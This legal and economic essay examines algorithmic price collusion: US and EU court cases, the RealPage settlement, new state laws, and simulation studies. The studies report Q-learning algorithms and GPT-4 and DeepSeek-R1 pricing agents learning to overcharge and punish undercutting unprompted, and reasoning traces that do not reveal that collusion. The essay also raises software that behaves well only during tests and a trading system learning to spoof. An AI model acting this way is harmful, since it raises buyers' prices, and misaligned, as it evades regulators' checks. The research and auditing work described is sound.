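The Las Vegas guests lost in the Ninth Circuit's *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025). They first claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use the software and follow its advice, but a trial judge dismissed that claim and they abandoned it on appeal. There they argued that the hotels' separate licences with Cendyn had together raised prices. The court said the licences only required Cendyn to supply software and the hotels to pay for it, and left each hotel free to set its own prices. It compared Cendyn to a research firm that tells several hotels their guests like to sleep late. The hotels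 might all start charging for late check-out, but they would still have every reason to compete. A hotel might also follow most of the software's advice simply because it trusts the software or finds it convenient.

This ruling was narrow. The guests had not alleged that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another, and the judges wrote that their analysis might change if Cendyn had done so. They also left open whether a firm restrains trade by giving a third party binding control over its prices.

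US competition agencies had taken a broader view. According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025), they argued that rivals can break the law by sharing an algorithm for their starting prices, even if their final prices differ. They also argued that a firm can join a conspiracy by accepting an invitation to act together, for example by signing up with a common software provider. In *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion*, the American Antitrust Institute objects that *Gibson* exempts from the rule of reason a common practice that experts agree can raise prices. Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 20 April 2026, which left the ruling in place without endorsing the Ninth Circuit's reasoning.

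The Atlantic City guests kept their hub-and-spoke claim, and on 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit let it proceed in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026). They allege that each casino-hotel continuously sent Cendyn its private prices and occupancy figures, that the software combined these with data from rival hotels to recommend prices, and that every hotel knew this. Cendyn allegedly told hotels to override the software only in "need and extreme circumstances" and scored them on how often they did. A Cendyn executive also publicly advised hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom" on price.

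The trial judge had found no rim, meaning no agreement among the hotels themselves, partly because they adopted the software at different times over fourteen years. The Third Circuit replied that the alleged conspiracy was in how the hotels used the software from 2018 onwards. It gave particular weight to the fact that casino hotels have an extra reason to fill their rooms, because guests gamble. Between 2017 and 2019 the hotels' occupancy fell by 8%, yet their room revenue rose by about 22%. In 2022 they rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. The judges could "think of no other explanation" than collusion for hotels keeping prices high as their rooms emptied.

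Other explanations are possible. One of the hotels, the Hard Rock, opened only in 2018, which may account for some of the revenue growth up to 2019. General inflation was about 14% between 2019 and 2022, so the later price rise was closer to 9% in real terms. A footnote in the opinion cites state reports in which gambling fell from about 72% of the industry's revenue in 2017 to about 55% in 2019, while rooms rose from 11% to 19%, so the hotels may have had less reason to attract gamblers with cheap rooms. None of this defeats the claim at this stage, because the court had to assume that the guests' allegations were true, but the guests will need better evidence to win.

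### How far the two rulings conflict

| | *Gibson* (Las Vegas) | *Cornish-Adebiyi* (Atlantic City) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim on appeal | Separate licences together raised prices | Hotels agreed to fix prices through the software |
| Confidential data | No alleged pooling | Alleged pooling, known to every hotel |
| 90% acceptance rate | May reflect trust or convenience | Supports an inference of agreement |
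| Higher prices with fewer guests | An ordinary pursuit of profit | Against a casino's interest unless its rivals do the same |
| Result | Claim dismissed | Claim goes back to the trial court |

The first two differences are enough to reconcile the results, and Mayer Brown's *Algorithmic Price-Fixing After Cornish-Adebiyi* (2026) suggests the rulings may not conflict. But the judges also drew different conclusions from similar facts about acceptance rates and profits. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, think the disagreement could bring the issue to the Supreme Court.

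Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus that claims of an agreement among software users can proceed if the users pooled confidential information, and will fail otherwise. The Open Markets Institute's *Amicus Brief* argues that pooling should not be essential, because the question is whether competitors centralised their decisions. This seems right in principle. Even the Ninth Circuit accepted that hotels would break the law if they agreed to follow one adviser, and it did not say that the adviser must use private data. Pooling is strong evidence of an agreement, because a firm would not normally let rivals benefit from its secrets, but it is not part of the definition of an agreement.

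### RealPage and the data a model may learn from

A developer can train a pricing model on every client's records, so that its weights reflect all of them, and then give it only one client's data when it recommends a price. This pools the clients' data without disclosing it to anyone. A settlement between the US government and RealPage directly addresses this possibility.

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US government sued it in August 2024, two years after an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. Prosecutors said one landlord began raising rents within a week of adopting the software and had raised them by more than 25% within 11 months. RealPage's lawyer says the company's use of data has led to lower rents and fewer empty flats.

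The two sides proposed a settlement in November 2025. The Justice Department (2025) told the court that the settlement treats training a model differently from runtime operation, which means using the model to recommend a price for a particular flat. At runtime, with limited exceptions, RealPage may not use private data from competing properties. It may train its models on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from a lease still in force.

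National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* lists further terms. RealPage must remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competing users' prices. Its models may not estimate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state. It must also stop surveying the market for sensitive information and accept a court-appointed monitor. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) includes no admission of wrongdoing, and Baker McKenzie's *Department of Justice Reaches Proposed Settlement with RealPage* notes that the settlement includes no financial penalty.

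The government was still defending its deal with RealPage in court in May 2026, according to *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026). In a July filing, the Justice Department (2026) referred to the judgment as entered. The court has also approved a federal settlement with Greystar, a landlord that manages more than 820,000 flats and houses. Courthouse News reports that Greystar separately agreed to pay nine states $7 million.

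These terms mostly regulate a model's inputs, which a monitor can check without knowing what anyone at RealPage intended. They do not guarantee competitive rents, because a model trained on year-old data could still learn that holding out for a higher rent is profitable, especially if most local landlords used the same software during that year. Common Dreams quotes Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the American Economic Liberties Project, calling the settlement a "sham" because fixing prices with public data is still price-fixing. Hepner is right if the landlords have agreed to follow the software, but *Gibson* suggests that using it with public data is legal if they have not.

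### What a firm's silence proves in the EU

The EU's leading case on shared software, *Eturas* (2016), concerned a much simpler program. Eturas ran a booking system for Lithuanian travel agencies. In 2009 it used the system's messaging service to tell them it would cap online discounts at 3%, then changed the software to apply the cap. Agencies could still offer bigger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps. Lithuania's competition authority fined Eturas and 30 agencies, some of which said they had never read the message.

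The EU's Court of Justice held that an agency that knew about Eturas's message on the discount cap could be presumed to have joined a concerted practice with the others, even if it never replied. The agency could rebut this presumption by objecting clearly to Eturas, reporting the cap to the authorities, or showing that it had consistently offered discounts above the cap. Sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency knew about it, but a national court could infer knowledge from the message together with other consistent evidence, if the agency had a fair chance to show that it had not read the message.

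*Eturas* therefore exposes a firm to liability for staying silent only if it knows what its software is doing. The ruling would be harder to apply to a learned model. A person chose the 3% cap and announced it, but a model that learned to discourage discounts would make no such announcement. An investigator would need other evidence that the firms knew, such as the vendor's marketing or discussions at user meetings. The Atlantic City guests rely on similar evidence.

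### High prices without an agreement

These cases all involve a shared tool, but rivals could each buy or build their own. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) reports findings that even simple pricing algorithms can lead to higher prices.

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each sells 1,000 litres a day and makes 20 cents a litre, or $200. If one cuts its price by a cent and all the drivers switch, it makes 19 cents on 2,000 litres, or $380 a day, until the other station matches the cut. It would gain $180 if the rival's manager took a day to respond, but only 63 cents if the rival's software responded in five minutes. After that, both stations would earn $10 a day less than before. Each station's software could learn from its own sales that price cuts reduce profit. Prices would then stay high through *tacit collusion*,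 in which rivals react to one another without agreeing to anything.

The Ninth Circuit noted that firms that consciously copy each other's decisions do not violate Section 1 without an agreement, and Article 101 lets each firm adapt intelligently to what its rivals do. Donald Turner, who later ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, defended this rule in 1962. He argued that a firm with few rivals cannot avoid thinking about how they will respond, and that a court could hardly order it to stop. Richard Posner, later a federal judge, replied in 1969 that such firms still choose to keep their prices high, and that buyers lose much as they would from a cartel.

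Turner's point about remedies is weaker for software. A court could order a firm to remove rivals' prices from its model's inputs, or to change its own prices less often. But either order would also stop a shop from quickly matching a cheaper competitor, which is one of the main ways competition lowers prices. A judge would need to know whether the model had learned to react to rivals in ways that keep prices high or in ways that lower them.

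The US Federal Trade Commission can act against "unfair methods of competition" without proving an agreement. In 1984, however, a federal appeals court overturned its case against makers of a petrol additive. The court held that, without an agreement, the commission needed evidence of an anticompetitive purpose or of the absence of any legitimate business reason. A firm whose model learned to keep prices high could give increased profits as its business reason for using the model. Discrimination claims that depend on intent face the same problem.

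### New laws on pricing algorithms

California and New York have passed statutes on shared pricing tools. California's AB 325, which took effect in January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data, even if public, to influence prices.

The law forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, which was mostly illegal already. It also forbids anyone who uses or distributes one from coercing another person into adopting its recommended price, even without an agreement among competitors. If Cendyn did pressure hotels not to override its software, a Californian hotel guest could try to rely on this second rule. The parties would likely dispute how much pressure counts as coercion.

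AB 325 also makes it easier to start a lawsuit under California's competition law. Claimants must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, but they need not allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. This rule might have helped the Las Vegas guests with their original claim, but they would still have had to prove an agreement at trial, because the rule changes only what claimants must allege.

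New York's law, in force since December 2025, applies only to residential rents. It forbids landlords to "knowingly or with reckless disregard" set rents or other lease terms on the advice of software that performs a "coordinating function". Software does this if it collects data such as prices or occupancy from at least two landlords, analyses it with an algorithm, and recommends terms. The law also covers companies that knowingly or recklessly help landlords avoid competing with each other, including by licensing them such software.

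New York's law sets an intent standard that is well suited to learned behaviour. It seems to require that a landlord knew, or recklessly ignored, how the software worked. The landlord need not have agreed anything with other landlords or expected rents to rise. A landlord can ask the vendor whether a product combines several owners' data, even if nobody can explain why it recommended $2,400 for a particular flat. However, the law may also ban tools that lower rents or fill empty flats faster, because tenants' lawyers do not have to prove any effect on prices. RealPage sued to block the law in November 2025, arguing that it violates the company's right to free speech.

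Neither statute is likely to cover the two petrol stations. California's applies only to an algorithm that at least two people use, and New York's applies only to software that collects data from at least two landlords. A firm that trains its own model on its own sales and rivals' advertised prices would usually fall outside both.

### Intel's rebates and the equally efficient rival

A full effects analysis can take a lot of work when one firm acts alone, as the *Intel* case shows. In 2009 the European Commission fined the chipmaker €1.06 billion, mainly for giving computer makers rebates if they bought all or nearly all of their processors from Intel. Discounts usually help buyers, so it was hard to tell a good offer from one that shut out Intel's smaller rival, AMD.

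The *as-efficient-competitor test* determines whether a rival with the same costs as the dominant firm could match its offer without losing money. Suppose a computer maker needs 100 chips. Intel's list price is $100, but it takes 10% off every chip if the customer buys all 100 from it, so the full order costs $9,000. The customer needs at least 80 Intel chips because its own buyers insist on them, so a rival can compete only for the other 20. If the customer buys only 80 from Intel, it loses the rebate and pays Intel $8,000. The rival must therefore supply the other 20 for no more than $1,000, or $50 each. If a chip costs $60 to make, an equally efficient rival cannot match the offer without losing money.

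If *P* is the list price, *r* the rebate and *s* the share of the order open to competition, the highest price the rival can charge is *P*(1 − *r*/*s*). In this example, that price is $50 when *s* is 20%, $60 (equal to cost) when *s* is 25%, and $75 when *s* is 40%. The same rebate can therefore pass or fail depending on an estimate of how many chips the customer might have bought elsewhere.

The Commission had argued that rebates of this kind were unlawful by nature, though it carried out the test anyway. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that when a dominant firm produces evidence that its rebates could not exclude rivals, the Commission must examine whether they could. It must consider the rebates' size, duration and market coverage, and whether the firm had a strategy to exclude equally efficient competitors. Intent is one piece of evidence about likely effects, and a claimant can win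 without it. In 2022 a lower EU court found errors in the Commission's calculations and annulled the whole fine, and the Court of Justice confirmed that result in October 2024.

By then, 24 years had passed since AMD's complaint. The Commission had more success with a second set of payments, which Intel made to get computer makers to delay or cancel particular AMD products. These payments had no plausible purpose except to hinder a competitor, so the Commission did not need the same calculations. It imposed a new fine of €376 million for them in 2023, and a court reduced the fine to about €237 million in December 2025.

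A pricing model could learn to offer rebates like Intel's if they increased long-term sales. The as-efficient-competitor test would work just as well on those rebates, because it uses only prices, costs and quantities. But a US claim of attempted monopolisation would still require someone with a specific intent to gain monopoly power.

### Google's ranking of rival shopping sites

*Google Shopping* concerned conduct carried out through ranking algorithms. Google ran a price-comparison service that competed with many smaller websites. It showed its own service in a prominent box with pictures near the top of its search results. Its algorithms demoted rival comparison sites, partly because they contained little original content, but Google did not apply those algorithms to its own service. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion.

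The Commission based its case on traffic. Even the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, on the fourth page of results, which few people open. After demotions, visits to certain rival sites fell suddenly by 85% in the UK and by up to 92% in Germany. Traffic to Google's own service in the UK rose 45-fold over the whole period. Google replied that these rivals had lost users for other reasons, such as the growth of Amazon, and that the Commission should have worked out what would have happened without the conduct.

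In 2021 the EU's General Court largely upheld the Commission's decision against Google. The Commission had to prove that the conduct could restrict competition, but not that any rival had closed or that shoppers had paid more. However, the court rejected the finding of harm in the separate market for general search engines, because the Commission had not shown even a potential effect there. In September 2024 the Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal. It held that the Commission must prove a causal link but does not always have to show what would have happened without the conduct or apply the as-efficient-competitor test.

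The Commission did not have to prove that Google's engineers meant to harm anyone, because abuse of a dominant position is an objective concept in EU law. Intent mattered only for the fine, which requires intention or negligence. The General Court considered the conduct intentional, but that finding requires only that a firm could not have been unaware that its conduct restricted competition.

The US Federal Trade Commission had investigated similar complaints and reached the opposite conclusion. It considered whether Google had changed its search results primarily to exclude competitors or to improve its product. In January 2013 it closed that part of its investigation, concluding that the changes could plausibly be justified as improvements even if they had harmed individual rivals. The two regulators did not have identical evidence, but an innocent explanation helped Google much more in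 the American case because the FTC focused on the company's main purpose.

An effects standard would not automatically prohibit a ranking model that learned to favour its owner's service. People at Google decided to treat its own service differently from its rivals. Suppose a search engine trained one model on users' clicks and applied it equally to every site. If the model ranked the company's own service first because users already knew the brand, rivals might lose just as much traffic. But the Commission would also have to show that the company had departed from normal competition, and equal treatment would be a good defence.

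The case took nearly 14 years from the opening of the formal investigation to the final judgment, and many of the rivals' businesses had shrunk or changed by then. The EU has since adopted a quicker rule for the largest platforms. Since March 2024, its Digital Markets Act has forbidden companies designated as "gatekeepers" to rank their own services more favourably than similar services from others. A regulator does not have to prove intent or lost traffic, and the company cannot defend itself by showing that users preferred the result.

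## Do pricing algorithms learn to overcharge without being told to, and can a test show it?

The two petrol stations in the earlier example kept their prices high because each station's software had learned that cutting prices was unprofitable. To test whether this happens, economists have put pricing algorithms in simulated markets and let them learn. Nobody tells the software to cooperate, so there would be little evidence of intent to meet an intent standard. An effects standard could still apply, but only if someone can measure the overcharge and distinguish it from ordinary pricing.

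### Two algorithms and fifteen prices

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes the experiment that started much of this research, a simulated market in which two firms sell similar products that each cost 1 to make. If each firm chose its best price against the other's, both would charge about 1.47, the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92. Each firm's algorithm could choose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price.

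Before setting a price, each algorithm saw only the two prices from the previous period. Afterwards it received its own firm's profit as a reward. It used a standard method called *Q-learning*, which keeps a table of estimates. There were 15 × 15 = 225 possible pairs of previous prices and 15 possible next prices, so the table had 3,375 entries. Each entry estimated the present and future profit from charging a given price in a given situation. After each period the algorithm updated one entry:

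new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α (0.15 in the main runs) sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and δ (0.95) sets how much future profit counts. The algorithm began by picking prices at random and gradually shifted to the price with the highest estimate. Its reward did not include the rival's profit, and the two algorithms could communicate only through their prices.

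To measure the results, Calvano and colleagues used the *profit gain*:

profit gain = (observed profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If the competitive profit is 100, the monopoly profit is 150 and a firm earns 140, its profit gain is (140 − 100) ÷ (150 − 100) = 0.8. A gain of 0 means full competition, and 1 means the firms do as well as a monopolist. The average gain was between 0.7 and 0.9 across the learning settings the researchers tried. In the setting they studied most closely, it was 0.85 with two firms, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

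The algorithms could have charged high prices simply because they had learned badly. To check, Calvano and colleagues waited until learning had finished, forced one algorithm to undercut the other for a single period, and then let it return to its learned strategy. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its price to about 1.54 in response. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the firm that undercut made less profit than if it had kept its price. The profit gain also fell to 0.16 when the researchers greatly reduced the weight on future profit, as expected if the prospect of later losses was keeping prices up. They concluded that the algorithms had learned to punish undercutting, which many economists regard as the mark of true collusion.

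### Language models that set prices

Unlike a Q-learning algorithm, which starts with no knowledge, a language model is already trained when it begins setting prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two pricing agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 into almost the same market for 300 periods. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of prices, along with its own sales and profits, and could write notes for its next turn. The prompt instructed each agent to maximise the user's long-run profit and did not mention cooperation or retaliation.

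The researchers compared two prompts that differed by only a few lines. One included an instruction not to take actions that "undermine profitability". The other included a statement that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Prices rose above the competitive level with both, but the profitability prompt led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. Models given the profitability prompt also answered correctly when asked whether undercutting sells more, so a lack of knowledge does not explain the difference.

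The models' notes help explain the difference, since those written under the profitability prompt warned against price wars more often. When the researchers replaced a model's notes with such a warning and reran the same period, its price rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup, so the content of the notes affected prices.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and the profitability prompt. Average profit was 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly, a profit gain of 0.43. That is well below GPT-4's result with the same prompt, but still a substantial overcharge.

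A shopkeeper could have written either prompt without appearing to intend to fix prices. Asking GPT-4 would not have revealed the problem either, because its answer was that it would not help a user collude. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) compared the reasoning that nine models wrote before setting prices with the models' behaviour. The model whose reasoning best reflected the structure of its decisions still charged more than the competitive price. Lee and Park conclude that reading a model's reasoning is not enough by itself to guard against collusion.

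The sellers in these experiments usually run the same model with the same instructions, which real competitors may not do. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers, mostly using the open-source model DeepSeek-R1. A "patient" seller was prompted to maximise profit over a long period.

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
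| One patient model, one focused on immediate profit | 10% |
| Two models, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| One patient model, one Q-learning algorithm that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

Differences between sellers in aims, data or type of algorithm reduced the overcharge, but a difference in model size did not, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it. The overcharge was larger with three sellers than with two, but took longer to develop.

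Technical choices that seem unrelated to competition can also affect prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market in which every buyer goes to the cheaper seller. Models that saw the full price history and set a new price every period kept prices high when they faced copies of themselves. Other models received a summary and issued a set of price probabilities only once every 25 periods, and their prices moved towards the competitive level. The second arrangement costs less to run, so a firm could charge competitive prices just because it wanted to save on computing.

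### Petrol stations and flats

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) had detailed price data for stations across the country but did not know which ones had bought the software. So they treated sudden changes in a station's pricing pattern, such as how often it changed its prices, as signs of adoption.

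Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might buy the software when its local market is already changing. The study therefore relied on adoption decisions made at each brand's headquarters. A brand's national policy affects whether a station gets the software but is unlikely to depend on what is happening between two stations on one road.

In a 2020 working paper, Assad and the same co-authors estimated that adoption raised margins by 9%, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with exactly two stations, margins did not change if one adopted and rose by 28% if both did. These percentages apply to the station's margin, not the pump price, so a 28% rise on a margin of 8 cents a litre would add just over 2 cents.

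This pattern rules out some innocent explanations. If the software had raised margins just by predicting demand better, stations without competitors should have benefited too. But the researchers could not see the algorithms. Two stations' algorithms might have learned separately to avoid price cuts, or matched each other's prices so quickly that cutting was pointless. The stations might also have used the same software supplier. And because the researchers inferred adoption from pricing patterns, they could have counted a station as an adopter when it had changed its strategy for some other reason. Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, write that adoption "may have softened competition".

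*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, by Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim, combines records of which American property managers adopted pricing software with data on rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019. Rents in buildings using the software rose more in booms and fell more in downturns than rents in other buildings in the same market, as they would if landlords were responding well to demand. But where more landlords used the software, rents were higher even in buildings without it, which better forecasting alone does not easily explain. Landlords may have adopted the software first in places where rents were going to rise anyway. Some rental software also pooled competitors' data, as in the *RealPage* case, so the study cannot show that separate algorithms learn to overcharge by themselves.

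### Slow learning and doubtful punishments

Sceptics doubt that the simulations are a good guide to real markets, partly because the algorithms learn so slowly. In one typical setting, Calvano and colleagues' algorithms needed an average of 850,000 periods to settle, which would take 97 years if prices changed once an hour. Firms could train their software in a simulation first, but much of what it learns may not carry over. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained algorithms with new partners, the profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.2. It then mostly recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

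Faster methods have weakened this objection. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that a more advanced class of algorithms learned to collude much faster in some runs, and that language models did so within 300 periods. The objection remains strong for Q-learning, but *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that many firms use Q-learning to set prices.

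The simulated markets are also very simple. Costs don't change, and the same firms usually compete throughout. When Calvano and colleagues let one firm enter and leave at random, the profit gain fell below 0.6. The outcome depends on the algorithm too. Bichler and colleagues tested seven standard learning algorithms against one another in their winner-takes-all market, and 25 of the 28 pairings ended close to the competitive price.

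A third criticism is that the high prices are real but punishment doesn't explain them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning algorithms in Calvano and colleagues' market. They found similarly high prices and the same response to a forced price cut. They then forced one algorithm to raise its price. In 960 of the pairs, the rival cut its own price, as it had after an undercut, and prices then returned to their old level. This suggests that the rival's cuts were not punishment, because a cartel would have little reason to punish a member for charging more.

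In about nine out of ten pairs of algorithms, prices settled into the same pattern from all 225 possible starting points. Their return to that pattern after an undercut is therefore weak evidence that the algorithms have a strategy for dealing with undercutting. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the most profitable response to each trained algorithm. A one-period price cut lost money in 92% of pairs, much as Calvano and colleagues had found. But a longer plan that took the rival's reactions into account would have increased profits by 17.5% on average. On this account, prices stay high because neither algorithm ever tries the more profitable moves.

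Calvano and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They noted that after a small undercut both algorithms cut their prices further before recovering, which looks more like punishment than a mechanical return. But a well-planned undercut would still be profitable, and that is stronger evidence than the price pattern, because a punishment that leaves undercutting profitable cannot be what stops firms from doing it. This finding may depend partly on training time, however. In five pairs trained until their strategies had stabilised, as in the original experiment, the best plan gained 10.4%.

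Customers pay the same high prices either way, so this dispute matters less under an effects standard than under a rule that requires an agreement. It does affect how a regulator should look for the problem, since *Learning to Charge More* (2025) warns that tests designed to find punishment can miss some high prices. The dispute might also affect the remedy. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired trained algorithms with rivals they had not trained against and switched off further learning, average prices fell from 67% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level to 13%. Separating algorithms that trained together could therefore lower prices, at least until they adapted to their new rivals.

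### Auditing a seller's own records

A regulator could try to use the profit gain as a test, but it would need to know the competitive and monopoly profits. Researchers can calculate these exactly in a simulation because they choose the costs and demand. In a real market, the regulator would have to estimate both. If the competitive profit in the earlier example were 130 instead of 100, the same observed profit of 140 would give a gain of 0.5 instead of 0.8.

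Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could obtain a firm's algorithm and test it in a simulation of its industry. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, note that such a test can cover only a small fraction of the situations an algorithm might face. A firm could also make its software behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions. Hartline and colleagues propose auditing records of real sales instead.

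The audit assumes that a competitive seller will earn about as much as it can, given its rivals' prices. If another price would repeatedly have earned more and the seller never switches to it, something other than competition may be influencing its prices. The profit it gave up is called *regret*.

Suppose a shop's algorithm sets the price each day, charging $9 on a random one day in twenty and $10 on the rest. The shop records the price, the number of items sold, and the probability with which the algorithm chose each price. It sells an average of 50 items a day at $10 and 80 at $9. Because the $9 days are random, their average sales are a fair estimate of what the shop would have sold per day at $9 on the other days.

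The auditor then compares profits. If each item costs the shop $6, charging $10 earns 50 × $4 = $200 a day and charging $9 earns 80 × $3 = $240, so the shop's regret is $40 for each day it charges $10. The auditor does not expect a new algorithm to find the better price immediately. But as evidence builds up, a competitive seller should move to $9 and its average regret should shrink towards zero, so a shop that keeps charging $10 fails the audit.

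In general, for each price *p* that the seller charged, the auditor looks for the replacement price *p′* with the largest average value of

(*p′* − *c*) × *x*(*p′*) − (*p* − *c*) × *x*(*p*)

where *c* is the cost of an item and *x*(*p*) is the number sold at price *p*. The auditor has to do this separately for each price charged. Hartline and colleagues give an example of a seller who can recognise customers unwilling to pay much. The seller charges them 0.30 and charges everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price for all customers would have earned more, so a simpler audit would find nothing wrong. But the seller would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, and the price-by-price audit detects this.

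### What the audit can miss, and whom it can wrongly accuse

An auditor needs a lot of data, because a few unusual days could distort the estimate for a price the algorithm rarely tries. The original audit also required the algorithm to give every price some chance of being chosen in every round, but most sellers would not want to experiment with absurd prices. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removed this requirement. Where a seller has not tried a price, the auditor assumes the highest regret consistent with the data. A seller can avoid some prices and still pass, but gaps in its records count against it.

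A failed audit does not prove collusion. An algorithm might also fail because it learns slowly or charges too little, since regret includes any profit the seller gave up. The method also assumes the seller's costs stay the same, which is rarely true of a petrol station. Hartline, Long and Zhang accept that some innocent sellers could fail, but argue the requirement is still fair because suitable algorithms already exist and firms can adapt other good ones at little cost. Their argument is more convincing for a large online retailer than for a small shop with few sales to learn from.

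A seller that overcharges can also pass the audit if the auditor doesn't know its costs. If the items in the example cost $8 instead of $6, charging $10 would earn $100 a day and charging $9 would earn only $80. Because $10 is the better price at any cost above about $7.33, an auditor who knew only that the cost was between $5 and $8 would have to pass the shop. Hartline, Wang and Zhang found the same problem with simulated Q-learning sellers. The audit detected their high prices when the auditor had a narrow range for their costs, but not when the range extended far above the true cost. A regulator could investigate what costs are reasonable in an industry, but that would make the audit slower and easier to dispute.

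The audit compares a seller with a competent competitive one, without examining anyone's intent or measuring harm to buyers. It therefore works more like an objective standard than a pure effects standard.

It would also change what the law forbids. The auditor takes rivals' prices in each round as given and ignores how they would react later. Either petrol station would therefore fail the audit for keeping its price up, because a one-cent cut would have nearly doubled its profit until its rival matched it. That conduct is generally legal today. Algorithms that meet the audit's standard already exist, which partly answers Turner's doubts about a remedy, but a legislature would first have to decide that firms should use them.

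## How do trading, contract and defamation law find a state of mind behind automated acts?

An auditor can check a seller's prices without asking what anyone at the firm was thinking. But under many rules on trading, contracts and defamation, the same act can be lawful or unlawful depending on what somebody intended or knew. When software carries out the act, courts have usually considered what the people behind it intended or knew.

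### Spoofing under American and EU rules

Spoofing means placing orders to mislead other traders, then cancelling the orders before anyone accepts them. *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), a decision of the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit, gives the example of a trader who wants to buy corn futures at $3.00 a bushel when the price is $3.05. The trader places a small order to buy at $3.00, then large orders to sell at $3.04, $3.03 and so on. Other traders see what seems to be a large supply of corn and lower their prices. Once someone fills the small order, the trader cancels the large ones.

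Congress banned spoofing in 2010, defining it as placing orders "with the intent to cancel" them before they trade. The definition needs intent because cancelling is normal. Michael Coscia, who was charged with spoofing, pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders. A trader who cancels because the market has changed does nothing wrong, but one who already plans to cancel when placing the order is guilty of spoofing, even if the price never moves.

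The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, defines manipulation mainly by its effects. An order counts as manipulation if it "gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals" about supply, demand or price, and the regulation expressly mentions algorithmic trading. A trader's only defence is to show that they had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice that a regulator has formally accepted, and regulators have accepted very few. Intent matters more in criminal cases, because a separate directive requires member states to criminalise serious manipulation when it is intentional.

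Suppose a firm trains a trading system to maximise profit, and the system learns the corn pattern because it is profitable. An EU regulator could rely on the order records. If the system's large orders almost never trade and it cancels them whenever a buyer comes close, they give a false impression of supply, and the firm's honest wish to make money would not be a defence.

The American ban on spoofing applies only if somebody intended to cancel the orders, and perhaps nobody at the firm knew about the pattern. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) quotes guidance from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, that "reckless trading, practices, or conduct" is not spoofing. So a firm that ignored an obvious risk might not have broken this rule. The CFTC has other options, including a broader anti-fraud rule that covers recklessness and a duty on registered firms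 to supervise their trading diligently.

### How prosecutors proved Coscia's intent

Coscia commissioned two trading programs and used them for about ten weeks in 2011. In one copper trade meant to buy five contracts, his software placed orders to sell 184. A full cycle of buying and selling took about two-thirds of a second. Over the ten weeks, the programs placed more than 450,000 large orders and earned Coscia $1.4 million.

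The programs' designer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. Park wrote the software to cancel the large orders in any of three cases: after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds; when the small order had traded in full; or when anyone accepted part of a large order. The last rule was especially damaging to Coscia, since a trader who wants to sell does not withdraw the offer as soon as a buyer appears.

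Coscia's trading records matched the program's design. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of his small orders traded, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders. Coscia replied that his orders were real and anyone could have accepted them. When asked earlier why only the large orders had these cancellation rules, he had said, "That's just how it was programmed." The jury convicted him, the judge sentenced him to three years in prison, and the Seventh Circuit upheld both the conviction and the sentence.

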